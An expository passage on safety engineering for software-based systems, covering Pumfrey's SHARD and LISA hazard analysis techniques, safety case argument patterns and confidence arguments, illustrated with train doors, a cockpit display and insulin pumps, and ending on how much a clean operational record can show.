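Pumfrey attributed the misuse mainly to a lack of suitable methods for finding out how real computer systems fail. People are tempted to treat a prediction as a fact when better data are hard to get.

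When an analysis has a clear role, analysts also know when to stop. If a projective analysis finds a serious flaw in a proposed design, the team can reject it without examining the rest. A confirmatory analysis is complete only when it has supplied evidence for every part of the safety argument.

The analysis has to start with the whole system because a component's failure matters to safety only through its effects on that system. A sensor that wrongly reports that a door is closed is dangerous if the train relies on it to release the brakes, but harmless if it only counts door movements for maintenance staff. Pumfrey regarded a list of component failures not connected to system hazards as component data, not safety analysis.

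This order is hard to keep to in practice. The computer is often the most complex part of a system and takes the longest to develop, so managers want to start on it before anyone has finished the system-level analysis. When the safety requirements arrive, the team adds fixes to a design it is reluctant to abandon, and the result is often more complicated and less robust. Bought-in components pose another problem because their failure behaviour may be unknown. Engineers can assume such a component will behave in the worst conceivable way and design the rest of the system to contain it, but Pumfrey thought this usually worked only for fairly small and extremely independent components.

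Once the system exists, a confirmatory analysis can answer two questions:

- Are the identified hazards managed acceptably? Their causes must be sufficiently improbable, or the system must detect and mitigate them appropriately.
- Does the system manage the hazards in the way its designers claim?

A hazard can be under control for a different reason than the designers claim. Suppose a train's designers claim that a detector that flags disagreement between the door sensors keeps the train from leaving with an open door. An analyst finds that the train does stay at the platform, but only because a separate interlock holds the brakes on. Pumfrey thought that such a mismatch pointed to a fault in the development process and should cause concern even if the system's behaviour seemed acceptable. It is also a practical danger, because designers who credit the detector might later remove the interlock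 to save money.

The question about the designers' claims therefore tests the point of intervention. An asserted mitigation can satisfy the question about acceptable management if the assertion happens to be true, but it fails the question about the designers' claims because it doesn't explain how the countermeasure works, so an analyst has no explanation to compare with the system.

Both questions start from hazards already identified, so neither will reveal a missing one. Pumfrey thought this made early analysis especially important for software. Software doesn't wear out, so its flaws come from mistakes in specifying or writing it. He read the evidence as showing that mistakes in the requirements were by far the most significant cause of software failing to work as intended, and that the most common safety problem was a specification that left out safety requirements altogether.

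### SHARD: following the information

Pumfrey developed Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) as a projective technique. He adapted it from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which chemical engineers examine the flow through a plant's pipes and use guide words such as "more" and "reverse" to think of ways the flow could go wrong. SHARD examines flows of information, such as the messages a door sensor sends to a controller. Designers usually think about what each part of a system does, so examining what passes between the parts can reveal problems they have overlooked.

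SHARD has five guide words. The examples in this table are invented and concern messages about whether a train door is locked.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | A broken wire stops all messages from the sensor |
| Commission | Information arrives when none should | The controller receives a repeat of the "locked" message from the previous station |
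| Early | The information arrives too soon | The sensor reports "locked" when the door has closed but the lock has not yet engaged |
| Late | The information arrives too late | A message that the door has reopened arrives after the train has started |
| Value | The information is wrong | The sensor reports "locked" while the door is open |

Analysts look for three kinds of cause for each deviation. The flow itself may fail, for instance because of a broken wire or a programming error in its source. Something outside the flow may disrupt it, such as a hardware fault or wrong data entering the source. The flow may also work properly but receive the wrong instructions, for example if the operating system runs a program at the wrong time.

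Next, they trace the effects, which can change from one kind of failure to another. In one of Pumfrey's examples, a function stops sending raw data, so the next function has nothing to filter and a data store keeps its old contents. A third function then reads the store and may calculate correctly from out-of-date data, so the omission becomes a wrong value. An alarm that responded only to missing messages might catch the original omission but would not detect the wrong value.

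The analysts then ask whether the system could ever detect the deviation, and whether the design includes a way to do so. Some failures are undetectable from inside the system. If the call button for a lift breaks, the lift's controller can't detect that somebody is waiting, because receiving no signal is normal when nobody has pressed the button.

A deviation needs further action if it has a plausible cause and a potentially hazardous effect that the design doesn't handle adequately. Otherwise, the analysts record why they consider it acceptable. If the design has to change, Pumfrey's order of preference is to eliminate the hazard, make it less likely, limit its effects and, as a last resort, provide warnings. For the bath, these remedies might be a heater that can't produce scalding water, a mixing valve, a tap that shuts off within a second of running too hot, and a warning light. He cautioned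 that extra protective mechanisms add complexity, which has its own safety implications.

Each row of the resulting table gives the guide word, the deviation, its effects and possible causes, the means of detection and protection, and a justification or recommendation. Such a row comes much closer to demonstrating mitigation than a row in an ordinary traceability matrix, because it connects the protection to a particular cause and effect.

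Pumfrey also told analysts to begin with the system's outputs and work backwards, since a computer can contribute to a hazard only through what it sends out. For the train, they would begin with the command that releases the brakes and ask what could make the controller give it while a door is open. Both sensors might wrongly report "closed", and the analysts would then have nothing to enter under detection, because the disagreement detector doesn't respond when the sensors agree. If they began with a single sensor instead, they could enter the detector as its protection and might stop there.

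Pumfrey stated that even a complete SHARD table should give confidence only that the system can be safe enough if the developers build it as described and follow the recommendations, not that safety has been achieved. He also insisted that analysts examine the design as it stands and record even obvious corrections as recommendations. He had learned this from a study of a computer-assisted braking system, in which he and a colleague treated their suggested changes as already made and so produced an analysis that matched no version of the design.

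### What the SHARD trials found

The five guide words are simpler than Pumfrey's original plan, a detailed table of guide words for each type of data and communication. A team of five tried the table on part of an aircraft's electronics. They argued about the wording, kept revising the table, and analysed only seven flows in two days. They did confirm a suspected hazard that was missing from the earlier hazard analysis. The team members told Pumfrey they would have preferred a few general prompts, and he dropped the table.

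He also concluded that a full team was worthwhile only for high-level analysis. The braking study went better with two people. They analysed 73 deviations in nine flows in about 300 hours, including much repetition as the design changed. One researcher who tried parts of it alone made significantly less progress per hour. The study also showed that analysts could not treat the software separately from the hardware and operating system, because faults in these could cause some of the most critical deviations.

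British Aerospace engineers did most of the work in a SHARD study of two missile launchers at opposite ends of a frigate. An interlock was supposed to prevent the launchers from firing at the same time, because the missiles' paths could cross above the ship. Pumfrey knew nothing about the system at the first meeting, but the group quickly identified the backup data link and the way the launchers switched to it as concerns. The engineers had already identified the same areas in their own analyses. This agreement is encouraging, but it shows only that SHARD could find known problems quickly. The engineers later recommended that their company adopt SHARD.

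In a trial, Chris Harper, formerly of British Aerospace Airbus, applied SHARD retrospectively to a partly completed design. The analysis cost less than 1/25 of the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warned that this comparison was distorted, because the analysis had revealed a problem that the real project team did not discover until it tested the system on a rig. A project without such an expensive late discovery would save much less. He thought it more realistic to conclude that SHARD cost about as much as other approaches, such as functional failure analysis.

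Engineers still use the method. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) repeats the five guide words as a way to examine how software contributes to system safety. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) apply them to a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. They reinterpret the guide words to cover physical actions, so "early" can mean the robot moves before the patient is ready, and "value" can mean it pushes too hard.

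Stefanakos and colleagues combined SHARD with STPA, using STPA for unsafe actions that arise from the interaction between people and the robot. They found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or misunderstanding the system's state rather than from broken components. They turned these findings into requirements meant to make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment.

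This combination addresses a gap that Pumfrey had acknowledged. SHARD can treat a human error as a wrong input to the computer, but he thought a proper analysis would have to treat people and computers as one system, including the feedback between them. He cited a survey of computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Its data were poor, but it attributed 92% of the deaths to failures in the interaction between people and computers, and only 3% to software failures.

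### LISA: protecting the monitor in a cockpit display

Pumfrey developed Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis (LISA) as a confirmatory technique after British Aerospace's military aircraft business needed evidence about a new cockpit display. The display's one critical hazard was that it might go on showing the pilot incorrect primary flight information.

The main countermeasure was a monitor. The display system sent its picture to the screen as a series of symbols, and additional hardware read back what had reached the screen. The monitor program then calculated which flight data would have produced that picture. If these data differed from those the system had received, the system blanked the screen and an identical standby system took over.

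However, the monitor shared its processors with less critical software, which the developers had written to a lower standard. A fault in that software might keep the monitor from running or overwrite its data. The usual solution, a separate set of processors, would have been very inefficient. The company therefore had to show that the less critical software could not interfere with the monitor.

In LISA, the analyst lists the resources that the software uses, because tracing the effect of every possible hardware failure in every program state would have been impossible. Some are physical, such as memory locations and the registers that control a device. Others are timing events, such as interrupts, which make a processor break off one task to deal with another. These lists are long but finite, and engineers can check them against the system's memory map and design documents.

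Before starting, the analyst and the project team agree on what will make a failure acceptable. In the cockpit study, an argument was complete if it showed one of the following:

- at least two independent mechanisms mitigate the failure
- the failure doesn't affect the critical software or the mechanisms that separate it from the rest
- the failure doesn't affect the separation but might affect the critical application software, in which case the analyst notes that this software needs further analysis

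The analyst then applies guide words like those in SHARD to each resource or group of similar resources. For a memory location, "omission" means a program can't use it when it should, and "commission" means a program can use it when it shouldn't. The analyst looks for causes in both hardware and software, traces the effects and writes an argument for why the result is acceptable. Pumfrey did not want these arguments to be long, but a reviewer had to be able to identify every component and mechanism involved.

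One of his examples concerns memory protection. The display computer had two memory management units, which control which programs can use which parts of memory. If either unit denied a program access, an error occurred and the system shut down. Separate sections of the start-up code configured the two units. The less critical software could therefore corrupt the monitor's data only if both units failed at the same time. Pumfrey altered details in the published examples because the project was sensitive, but he described their style and technical content as representative.

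This short argument gives the cause, the place where the countermeasure acts, the backup and the path that remains. A reviewer who doubts the argument can see what to examine, such as whether the two sections of start-up code are really separate. The argument still needs evidence that the mechanisms work. For some of the more complicated ones, Pumfrey recommended bench tests in which engineers introduce faults to see whether the system responds as predicted.

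He also assumed that all the less critical software would always behave in the worst conceivable way. If the monitor was safe even then, no later change to that software could invalidate the argument. This avoids the difficulty in the drone example, where engineers had to work out whether a new way of fetching airspace data had undermined the safety case. However, the separation must then withstand anything the other software might do.

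The work took about ten person-months over 30 months. Pumfrey carried out the analysis himself and spent about four of those months understanding the design, which was documented in roughly 1,250 pages. His report contained 98 pages of safety analysis. He found no safety problems in the design, but he found places where the documents did not make its intent clear. The project adopted all the additional self-tests he suggested.

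At the reviewers' request, the report also included a functional failure analysis of two custom chips. The LISA tables contained every failure mode in that analysis and a few more, but they were harder to read, which is a drawback for a method meant to help reviewers.

Pumfrey concluded that the display was suitable for its intended use, with strong qualifications. He had examined the design, so someone still had to verify that the finished system matched it. He also assumed the earlier hazard assessments were correct and did not assess how often the screens would go blank. A blank screen was safe only if it was rare and usually lasted no more than a few seconds. If it happened too often, or if both systems failed together, the countermeasure could itself become a hazard.

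The display was also a fairly easy case. It could stop safely at almost any time, whereas a system that had to keep working after a failure would have been far harder to argue for. It also had only two classes of software to keep apart and a fixed allocation of memory.

### Failures that nobody suggests

It is hard to say how much better these techniques are than the alternatives. Pumfrey considered a controlled comparison impractical for real projects, because accidents are too rare to count and developing the same system twice would cost too much. If the same people tried both techniques, they would carry ideas from one to the other, and if a different group tried each technique, differences in ability might explain the results.

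The evidence for the principles is thin as well. Pumfrey derived many of them from problems in the SHARD studies, so it means little that SHARD satisfies them. LISA is a better test because he developed it afterwards. He hardly had to change it during its first large application, but this was a single project. LISA also departs from the principle of starting at the system level, because he designed it partly for cases where the full context is unknown. By the end of the thesis he doubted that the seventh principle was a general principle. He still thought projective analysis was important for software, but this was a point about the whole safety process and gave no guidance on designing a confirmatory technique like LISA.

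The most serious limit is that a complete LISA argument has to consider every way the real resources can fail, and Pumfrey accepted that nobody can guarantee this. He thought LISA was no worse than any other analysis in this respect, and proposed that reviewers agree on whether the set of failures was acceptably complete. Such an agreement is useful, but reviewers with similar training may all overlook the same failure.

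SHARD has the same limit. Pumfrey expected analysts to suggest some deviations that are impossible and almost certainly to miss some that are possible. An impossible deviation wastes only a little time, because analysts can dismiss it when they find no plausible cause. A possible deviation that nobody suggests never gets a row in the table, and the table looks just as complete without it. Engineers can tell whether the analysts missed a failure or its countermeasure did not work only after the failure occurs in service, by checking whether it was in the table.

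## Argument patterns that carry the causal chain

Even a thorough hazard analysis does little to help a reviewer if the safety argument cites all of it as a single item of evidence. The causes and countermeasures stay in the analysts' tables, and the argument may claim only that the hazard was mitigated. An argument pattern is a template for part of a safety argument, with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system. It can help if its designer includes a blank for the cause.

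Engineers were already reusing arguments in the 1990s, mostly by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, point out two dangers of this: an assumption that was true of the old system might be false of the new one, and if an argument proved faulty, nobody could easily tell which other safety cases contained it. Their remedy was patterns, an idea borrowed from the architect Christopher Alexander, who tried to record what makes places pleasant to use. Software designers had already adapted the idea.

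In Kelly and McDermid's version, a pattern consists of a GSN diagram and a written description of when to use it, what work remains after using it and which mistakes to avoid. Curly brackets in the diagram mark blanks to fill in, such as {Hazard X}. Other symbols show where to repeat a claim, for example once for each hazard, or choose between ways of supporting it.

One pattern is for arguing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. For each hazard with a tolerable risk, the writer claims that the hazard cannot be avoided without giving up some benefit, that engineers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. The writer has to state the measures but not the causes they act on. For example, if the hazard is scalding bath water, the writer could truthfully list a mixing valve even if it was fitted to the kitchen tap,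 where it would have no effect on the bath water.

### From hazard to countermeasure in three modules

The pattern that Gleirscher and Carlan propose does have blanks for causes. It consists of three modules, which engineers join into one argument:

- **Module M** divides the claim that the system is safe into claims about particular hazards. Some are dangerous events of the whole system, which come from a fault tree or STPA. Others are dangerous failures of single parts, which come from an FMEA.
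- **Module CR**, for causal reasoning, connects each hazard to its causes and pairs each cause with a change to the design.
- **Module HC**, for hazard countermeasures, supports each design change with claims that engineers have identified the requirements for it, implemented them and verified them.

Module CR has a different version for each analysis technique. With a fault tree, the writer makes a claim for each minimal cut set that has a comparatively high probability, and argues that a design change eliminates the cut set or makes it rare enough. With an FMEA, the writer makes a claim for each failure mode with a high risk priority number, and several design changes may address the same failure mode. With STPA, the writer starts from an accident and works through the hazards and unsafe control actions to a design change. In every version, the writer can add measures in the development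 process, such as reviews or checks of material quality.

For the train door, Gleirscher and Carlan develop one cut set and one failure mode. In outline, the argument runs from the top claim down to the evidence like this:

- The train door control system is safe because engineers have mitigated its hazards. (M)
  - They have mitigated the event "train departs with open doors". (M)
    - A design change called "robust sensors" eliminates the cut set in which the optical encoder and the infrared sensors are both faulty. (CR)
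      - Engineers have identified the requirements for robust sensors, implemented them and verified them, with evidence for these claims. (HC)
  - They have mitigated the failure mode "door controller calculates wrong door position". (M)
    - The analysts identified this failure mode correctly. (CR)
    - Robust sensors make it less likely. (CR)
    - Fault detection in the controller also addresses it. (CR)
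      - The requirement is "controller detects data inconsistencies". (HC)
      - Engineers have built the fault detection, with one item of evidence. (HC)
      - They have verified it, with another item of evidence. (HC)
    - Somebody checks the wiring and the use of the sensors when assembling the system. (CR)

Module M also contains claims that the example does not develop, about a door that stays closed in an emergency and about a loss of power to the door motor's drive circuit.

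A reviewer can see which failures the robust sensors should prevent, and can object to a particular step. But the example doesn't explain why a countermeasure stops the failures it is paired with. Suppose the writer had paired the cut set with the fault detection instead, and the detection only compared the two kinds of sensor, like the disagreement detector discussed earlier. Engineers could truthfully claim that they had identified, implemented and verified the requirement to detect inconsistent data, but the cut set would remain. Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern allows this mistake, although their own example avoids it.

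### Citing the whole fault tree

Kelly's earlier, simpler pattern, "Fault Tree Evidence", cites an entire fault tree as one item of evidence. The Safety Critical Systems Club still includes the pattern in its online catalogue and describes its purpose as showing what kinds of claim a fault tree can support. In an example from Kelly and McDermid, a circle labelled "Fault Tree Analysis" supports the claim that a hazard has a probability of less than one in a million per year. The industrial press argument in *Combining Software Evidence* is slightly more specific because it cites the tree's cut sets as evidence, but it makes no separate claim about each one.

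If the argument cited the whole tree as evidence, a reviewer would have to open the tree to learn that the encoder and the infrared sensors must both fail before the train can leave with an open door. Even then, the tree might not show which design change addresses which cut set. The finer argument should also be easier to maintain. If a supplier changes the encoder, engineers can start with the claims about cut sets that include it, whereas a circle for the whole tree shows only that something in it may have changed.

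If a safety argument cites the whole fault tree, the writer doesn't have to choose which cut sets to include. Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern covers only the more probable ones, so somebody has to justify leaving out the others. In the earlier fault tree with invented numbers, a controller fault accounted for 10 of the 11 chances in a million that the train would leave with an open door. An argument that covered only the two faulty sensors would address about 9% of that probability, however detailed it was. A writer can avoid this by citing the whole tree as evidence for the list of cut sets, then making separate claims about the important ones.

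### What the student trial showed

Gleirscher and Carlan developed their pattern for a practical course with 18 master's students. After training in the three analysis techniques, the students worked in groups of three on an anti-lock braking system, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and the train door. They then devised countermeasures and wrote safety arguments, helped by an extra tutorial on an early version of the pattern. Four of the six groups were able to use it directly to turn their analyses into an argument.

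This suggests that most trained beginners can apply the pattern. The trial doesn't show that the pattern leads to better arguments, because the paper reports no comparison with groups working without it and no test of whether reviewers found mistakes more easily. The students were also arguing about countermeasures they had just devised, while engineers in industry often work with old designs and components from suppliers. The paper doesn't explain why two groups could not use the pattern directly, and that explanation might have been more informative than the four successes. Gleirscher and Carlan called the trial preliminary and planned an experiment with practitioners.

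They also acknowledge several limits of the pattern. For simplicity, it leaves out failures with a shared cause, although some versions of fault tree analysis and FMEA can cover them. This matters a lot for the train door, because more reliable sensors help much less if some of their failures are shared. An argument that pairs the faulty sensors with "robust sensors" would look the same whether or not the sensors share failures.

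The pattern also doesn't cover whether the evidence is adequate. The writer can attach a test report to the claim that engineers verified a requirement, but has to justify elsewhere that the testers ran the right tests. Gleirscher and Carlan argue only informally that the pattern produces sound arguments, because module CR follows the logic of the hazard analysis and module HC attaches a verified countermeasure to each hazard. Both reasons would still be true if somebody paired the faulty sensors with the wrong countermeasure.

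### Separating the causal chain from doubts about it

A careful engineer will want to add reasons to believe an argument like the one for the train door, such as the analysts' experience or the testers' thoroughness. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues observed in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that writers tend to include anything that might affect safety. This makes the argument long and rambling, and its gaps hard to spot.

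One proposed remedy is a strict rule that everything in the safety argument must have a direct role in the causal chain to the hazard. Every claim must be about the system, its parts or their properties. Test reports and other development documents can appear only as evidence or context. Reasons for believing the safety argument go into a separate confidence argument. For a train, "the interlock holds the brakes on while a door is open" belongs in the safety argument, and "the testers used the current version of the interlock" belongs in the confidence argument.

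Under this rule, some of Gleirscher and Carlan's claims would have to move or change. The claim that analysts identified a failure mode correctly is about the analysis, not the train, so it belongs in the confidence argument. The wiring check is a development step, so the safety argument would instead claim that the sensors are wired correctly and cite the record of the check as evidence.

In a GSN diagram, a line between two elements represents a step in the argument, and a small black rectangle on the line marks an "assurance claim point", where a confidence argument supports that step. The step may be an inference from lower claims to a higher one, the use of context such as a hazard list, or the use of evidence to support a claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added claim points to the GSN standard in 2021.

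In a confidence argument, engineers give grounds for believing a step in the safety argument, identify what they still don't know, and explain why those gaps are not serious enough to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. For example, engineers may claim that a program always returns a value without having checked it for infinite loops. The check could support or refute the claim, so listing the gaps also helps engineers see where they might find evidence against their own argument. They can respond to a gap by collecting more evidence, changing the design (for instance, by adding a hardware backup), or limiting the conditions in which people use the system.

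A claim point would have been useful in the train door argument with the wrong countermeasure. The doubtful step is the inference from "engineers have built and verified the fault detection" to "the two faulty sensors can no longer cause the hazard". Anyone asked to justify that inference would have to consider what happens when both sensors are wrong in the same way.

### An insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a hypothetical insulin pump. In the safety argument, claims about five hazards support the claim that the pump is safe enough for routine use. The hazards are dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), dangerously high blood sugar (hyperglycaemia), electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

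Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, so the argument next covers each way the pump delivers insulin: a continuous background supply, extra doses at meals or to correct blood sugar, and priming. The argument then splits the extra doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not.

Each of these steps could have an unnoticed gap. Some pumps communicate by Bluetooth, and an attacker might use the connection to trigger a dose. If the definition of a commanded infusion doesn't make clear whether it includes such a dose, the engineers responsible for each branch of the argument could assume that the other branch covers it. A confidence argument for the definition should expose this problem.

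Another confidence argument concerns the pump's design document, because the safety argument may not apply if the document doesn't match the pump. A word processor might have corrupted the file, somebody might have cited the wrong version, or a patient might have altered the pump. On corruption, Hawkins and colleagues reply that there are no reports of such word processor faults and that tests of the pump itself would reveal an error in the document. On alterations, they reply that there are no reports of tampering and that checks within the pump would probably detect it and raise an alarm.

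Those checks show that the rule can be hard to apply consistently. A check that detects an altered pump and raises an alarm acts on the causal chain from the alteration to a wrong dose. It is therefore a countermeasure, so by the paper's own rule it belongs in the safety argument. If only the confidence argument mentions the check, a designer who wants to simplify the pump might not realise that the patient's safety depends on it.

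The rule doesn't prevent bare assertions either. "Hazard 1 mitigated" is a claim about the system, so the rule allows it, and the paper's simplified diagrams contain this claim with a single circle of evidence beneath it. The rule keeps irrelevant material out of a safety argument but doesn't ensure that the argument includes the cause and the countermeasure. Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern ensures that both are included but doesn't keep irrelevant material out, so the two are more useful together.

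### Five principles for software

Software makes the causal chain harder to preserve because engineers design it in stages, from general requirements to detailed code, and each stage can lose the connection to the hazard. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins et al., 2013) presents "4+1" principles as common to software safety standards across industries. The "+1" is a principle that applies to each of the other four. The questions in this table apply the principles to an imaginary software-controlled train interlock.

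| Principle | What engineers must do | Example for the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards | Which software errors could release the brakes while a door is open? |
| 2 | Preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them into more detailed ones | If the detailed requirement is to wait until a switch reads "closed", does that reading always mean that the door is closed? |
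| 3 | Satisfy the requirements | Do tests show that the software keeps the brakes on when a door is open? |
| 4 | Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | After a restart, could the software treat a door as closed before it has received any data? |
| 4+1 | Match the confidence in all this to the software's contribution to the risk | How much evidence does the software need if a separate circuit also holds the brakes? |

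The question about the switch is a real one, as the Class 321 train with the detached door leaf showed.

*Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) connects each principle to part of an argument pattern. The writer begins with every way the software could contribute to a hazard. If an aircraft displays the wrong altitude, the software may have supplied a wrong value or failed to pass on the right one. The argument then repeats at each level of the design. The writer must show that the more detailed requirements produce the intended behaviour, and a trace link between the requirements is not enough to show this. The writer must also show that the new level has not introduced dangerous behaviour of its own. The confidence argument covers the 4+1 principle.

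In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues applied such patterns in two industrial case studies. The first was of a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle. One requirement was that the vehicle maintain its last good path if it lost its GPS signal. This described a remedy but left unclear what the software might do wrong. To use the pattern, the researchers had to add that the software might fail to plan a safe path without GPS.

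The remedy was also dangerous because, without GPS, the vehicle had to estimate its position from its own movements. The error in this estimate could grow without limit, so the vehicle might hit an object it had planned to avoid. Under a more detailed requirement, the vehicle therefore had to stop after 30 seconds without a signal. The researchers also noted that, because it was a military vehicle, an enemy might capture it once it stopped.

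The other case study examined aircraft software in which a safety monitor blocked dangerous outputs from the main controller. The developers planned to test the smallest parts of the monitor against their design specification. Applying the pattern showed that these tests would not provide evidence of safety unless somebody also showed that the specification captured the monitor's required safety properties. The developers commented that many of the activities they concentrated on were for general assurance and did not address any specific contribution of the software to a hazard.

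The researchers came from York, where the patterns originated, and did not compare their results with those of engineers working without patterns. But they found specific gaps, and in the aircraft project they found them early enough for the developers to respond before the software was finished. They also concluded that users would need clearer guidance for large, complex safety cases.

### Challenging the argument while writing it

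A pattern helps engineers write down a causal chain but doesn't make them doubt it. In 2025 Richard Hawkins addressed this in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, which describes a method with six stages:

1. Write one level of the safety argument, following the rule that every claim has a direct role in the causal chain.
2. Look for significant challenges to that level.
3. Decide how to deal with each challenge.
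4. Carry out those decisions, then return to stage 1 for the next level of detail.
5. Have people who did not write the safety case review it. They can do this at several points during development.
6. Monitor the system in use, and update the safety case when the system or the evidence changes.

A challenge can rebut a claim with evidence that it is false, or undercut the argument by showing that the support for a claim is inadequate. A record of a train leaving with an open door would rebut the claim that the interlock always prevents this. Finding that a fault detector reports no fault when both sensors are wrong would undercut the argument that the detector prevents such departures, even if no train had ever left with an open door.

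Engineers can respond to a challenge by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an argument about how people operate the system, or arranging to monitor the system for signs that the challenge is correct. Hawkins demonstrates these responses on another insulin pump, whose hazard log initially lists only hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and infection.

| Challenge | Response |
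|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about the engineers' qualifications, independent review and document control |
| Somebody may modify the pump and make it unsafe | A refutation, based on tests before release, that there is no credible way to modify it |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | An operational argument about the manual, training and independent audits |
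| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the analysts searched for hazards, and a way for users to report new ones |
| A report describes allergic reactions to the materials of earlier pumps | An addition to the hazard log and a new claim about this hazard |

The example is rather convenient because the 2011 argument for an insulin pump already included allergic reactions. The new version therefore shows how to deal with a missing hazard but not how likely the method is to find one. The example also stops after the first level of the argument, so the challenges concern documents, users and the hazard log, not what might make the pump deliver too much insulin or what would stop it. The method would probably be most valuable further down, where engineers pair causes with countermeasures. Hawkins says further work will test the method on more complex examples and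 with independent developers.

He wants the writers of the safety case to challenge it themselves, because an outsider who finds a serious problem at the end of development may be too late to influence the design. This should also reduce confirmation bias. However, someone who missed a cause when writing the argument may well miss it again when challenging it, so self-review can't replace the independent review in stage 5.

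### When detail makes an argument too long

This much detail could make an argument too long to review properly. One of the hazard logs that Nair and colleagues examined had more than 500 entries. If each entry were a hazard with five causes, and each cause had one countermeasure, repeating the three claims in module HC for every cause would produce 500 × 5 × 3 = 7,500 claims. A three-part confidence argument for each claim would add 22,500 more. The figure of five causes is invented, but even two causes per hazard would produce 12,000 claims in total, including the confidence arguments.

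Writing so many claims is also laborious. According to Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2018), engineers largely have to build these arguments by hand even with existing software, and may fill in a pattern by copying and pasting. That could bring back the problem that Kelly and McDermid wanted patterns to solve, since a writer who pastes the same three claims under every cause may not consider whether they are true.

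The causes are already in the fault tree and the countermeasures in the design documents, so a short argument leaves the reviewer to put them together. A longer argument might therefore take less time to review. This is uncertain because neither Gleirscher and Carlan nor Hawkins and colleagues (2011) timed reviewers with long and short versions. Hawkins and colleagues report that separating the two kinds of argument made the safety argument clearer and smaller, but they call this experience preliminary and give no figures.

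Another reply is to divide the argument into modules. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, describe a version of GSN in which a claim in one module can refer to a claim in another. They also suggest grouping requirements by software component when there are too many to handle at once. This makes an argument easier to navigate, but they acknowledge that grouping does not affect how the argument supports each requirement, so a reviewer checking everything still has as much to read. Modules also make it easier to miss a shared cause. If the encoder and the infrared sensors are in different modules, each module could contain a correct argument about its own sensor without mentioning that both use the same power supply.

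Separate arguments for different readers can help more. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, propose a separate argument about operation, linked to the safety argument at marked points. A pump's operators could then see which safety claims depend on their work without reading about the design of its software. Similarly, Hawkins suggests keeping the history of challenges available but hiding it until a reader asks for it. A busy reader may look only at the safety argument and miss the doubts about it, though a claim point on the diagram at least shows that there is more to read.

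Selecting by risk reduces the amount of material in a safety argument, while modules and separate arguments only reorganise it. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a large safety case may be unable to include a confidence argument for every step, and recommend concentrating on the steps that reduce risk the most. Gleirscher and Carlan likewise include only the more probable cut sets and the failure modes with high risk priority numbers.

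This is the most practical reply, but it depends on estimates that may be wrong. In the invented figures for the train door, a failure of both sensors is a tenth as likely as the controller fault if the sensors fail independently, so a writer might reasonably leave it out. If 5% of the sensor failures are shared, a failure of both is about five times as likely as the controller fault. The writer would then have omitted the most probable path to the hazard, and would have had to examine that path in some detail to find out.

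## Evidence of mechanism and evidence of outcome

Tracing every important path to a hazard takes a lot of work, so someone might propose counting accidents instead. If a hundred trains with a new door interlock run for years and none leaves with a door open, a passenger may not care which link of the causal chain the interlock acts on.

The interlock's wiring and the way it holds the brakes on are mechanism evidence, which concerns how a countermeasure interrupts a causal chain. The years without an open door are outcome evidence, which shows that the harmful event became rarer, whatever the reason. The argument that outcome evidence is enough has four premises:

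1. The purpose of a countermeasure is to make harm rarer.
2. A long record of real use measures how rare the harm is.
3. The record covers every cause that arose, including causes that no analyst thought of.
4. Future use will resemble past use in every respect that affects the harm.

The third premise describes a real advantage, since a fault tree contains only what somebody thought to put in it. People who insist on mechanism evidence can accept the first three premises. Their own argument is aimed at the fourth:

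1. A claim of mitigation is about the future, when the system may meet new situations or have a changed design.
2. A record covers only the situations and designs it came from.
3. Nobody can tell which differences matter without knowing what kept the harm rare.

If this is right, anyone who relies on a record of past outcomes is assuming something about their causes. The main question is how often that assumption is safe enough to leave unexamined. Even when nothing changes, the record must also be long enough to support the claim.

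### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that trains have made n departures and none left with a door open. If the probability of an open door is p each time, and the departures are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 departures without an open door, an engineer can therefore claim a rate below about 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million by counting alone takes about 3 million such departures. If the door is open on one departure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million departures.

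A train that makes 300 departures a day would take 27 years to reach 3 million, but a hundred such trains would take only 100 days. Counting can therefore work for frequent operations and large fleets. However, the departures must be typical of later use, and 3 million departures in a dry summer provide little evidence about the effect of ice on the door sensors. The record also doesn't exist yet when somebody has to decide whether the first train may carry passengers.

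For the most critical systems, the numbers are hopeless. A common target for flight control in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single computer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. Someone with no other evidence who has watched a program run for t hours without failing should expect it to survive another s hours with a probability of

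t / (t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are only even, and the probability of a million more is about 1 in 1,000.

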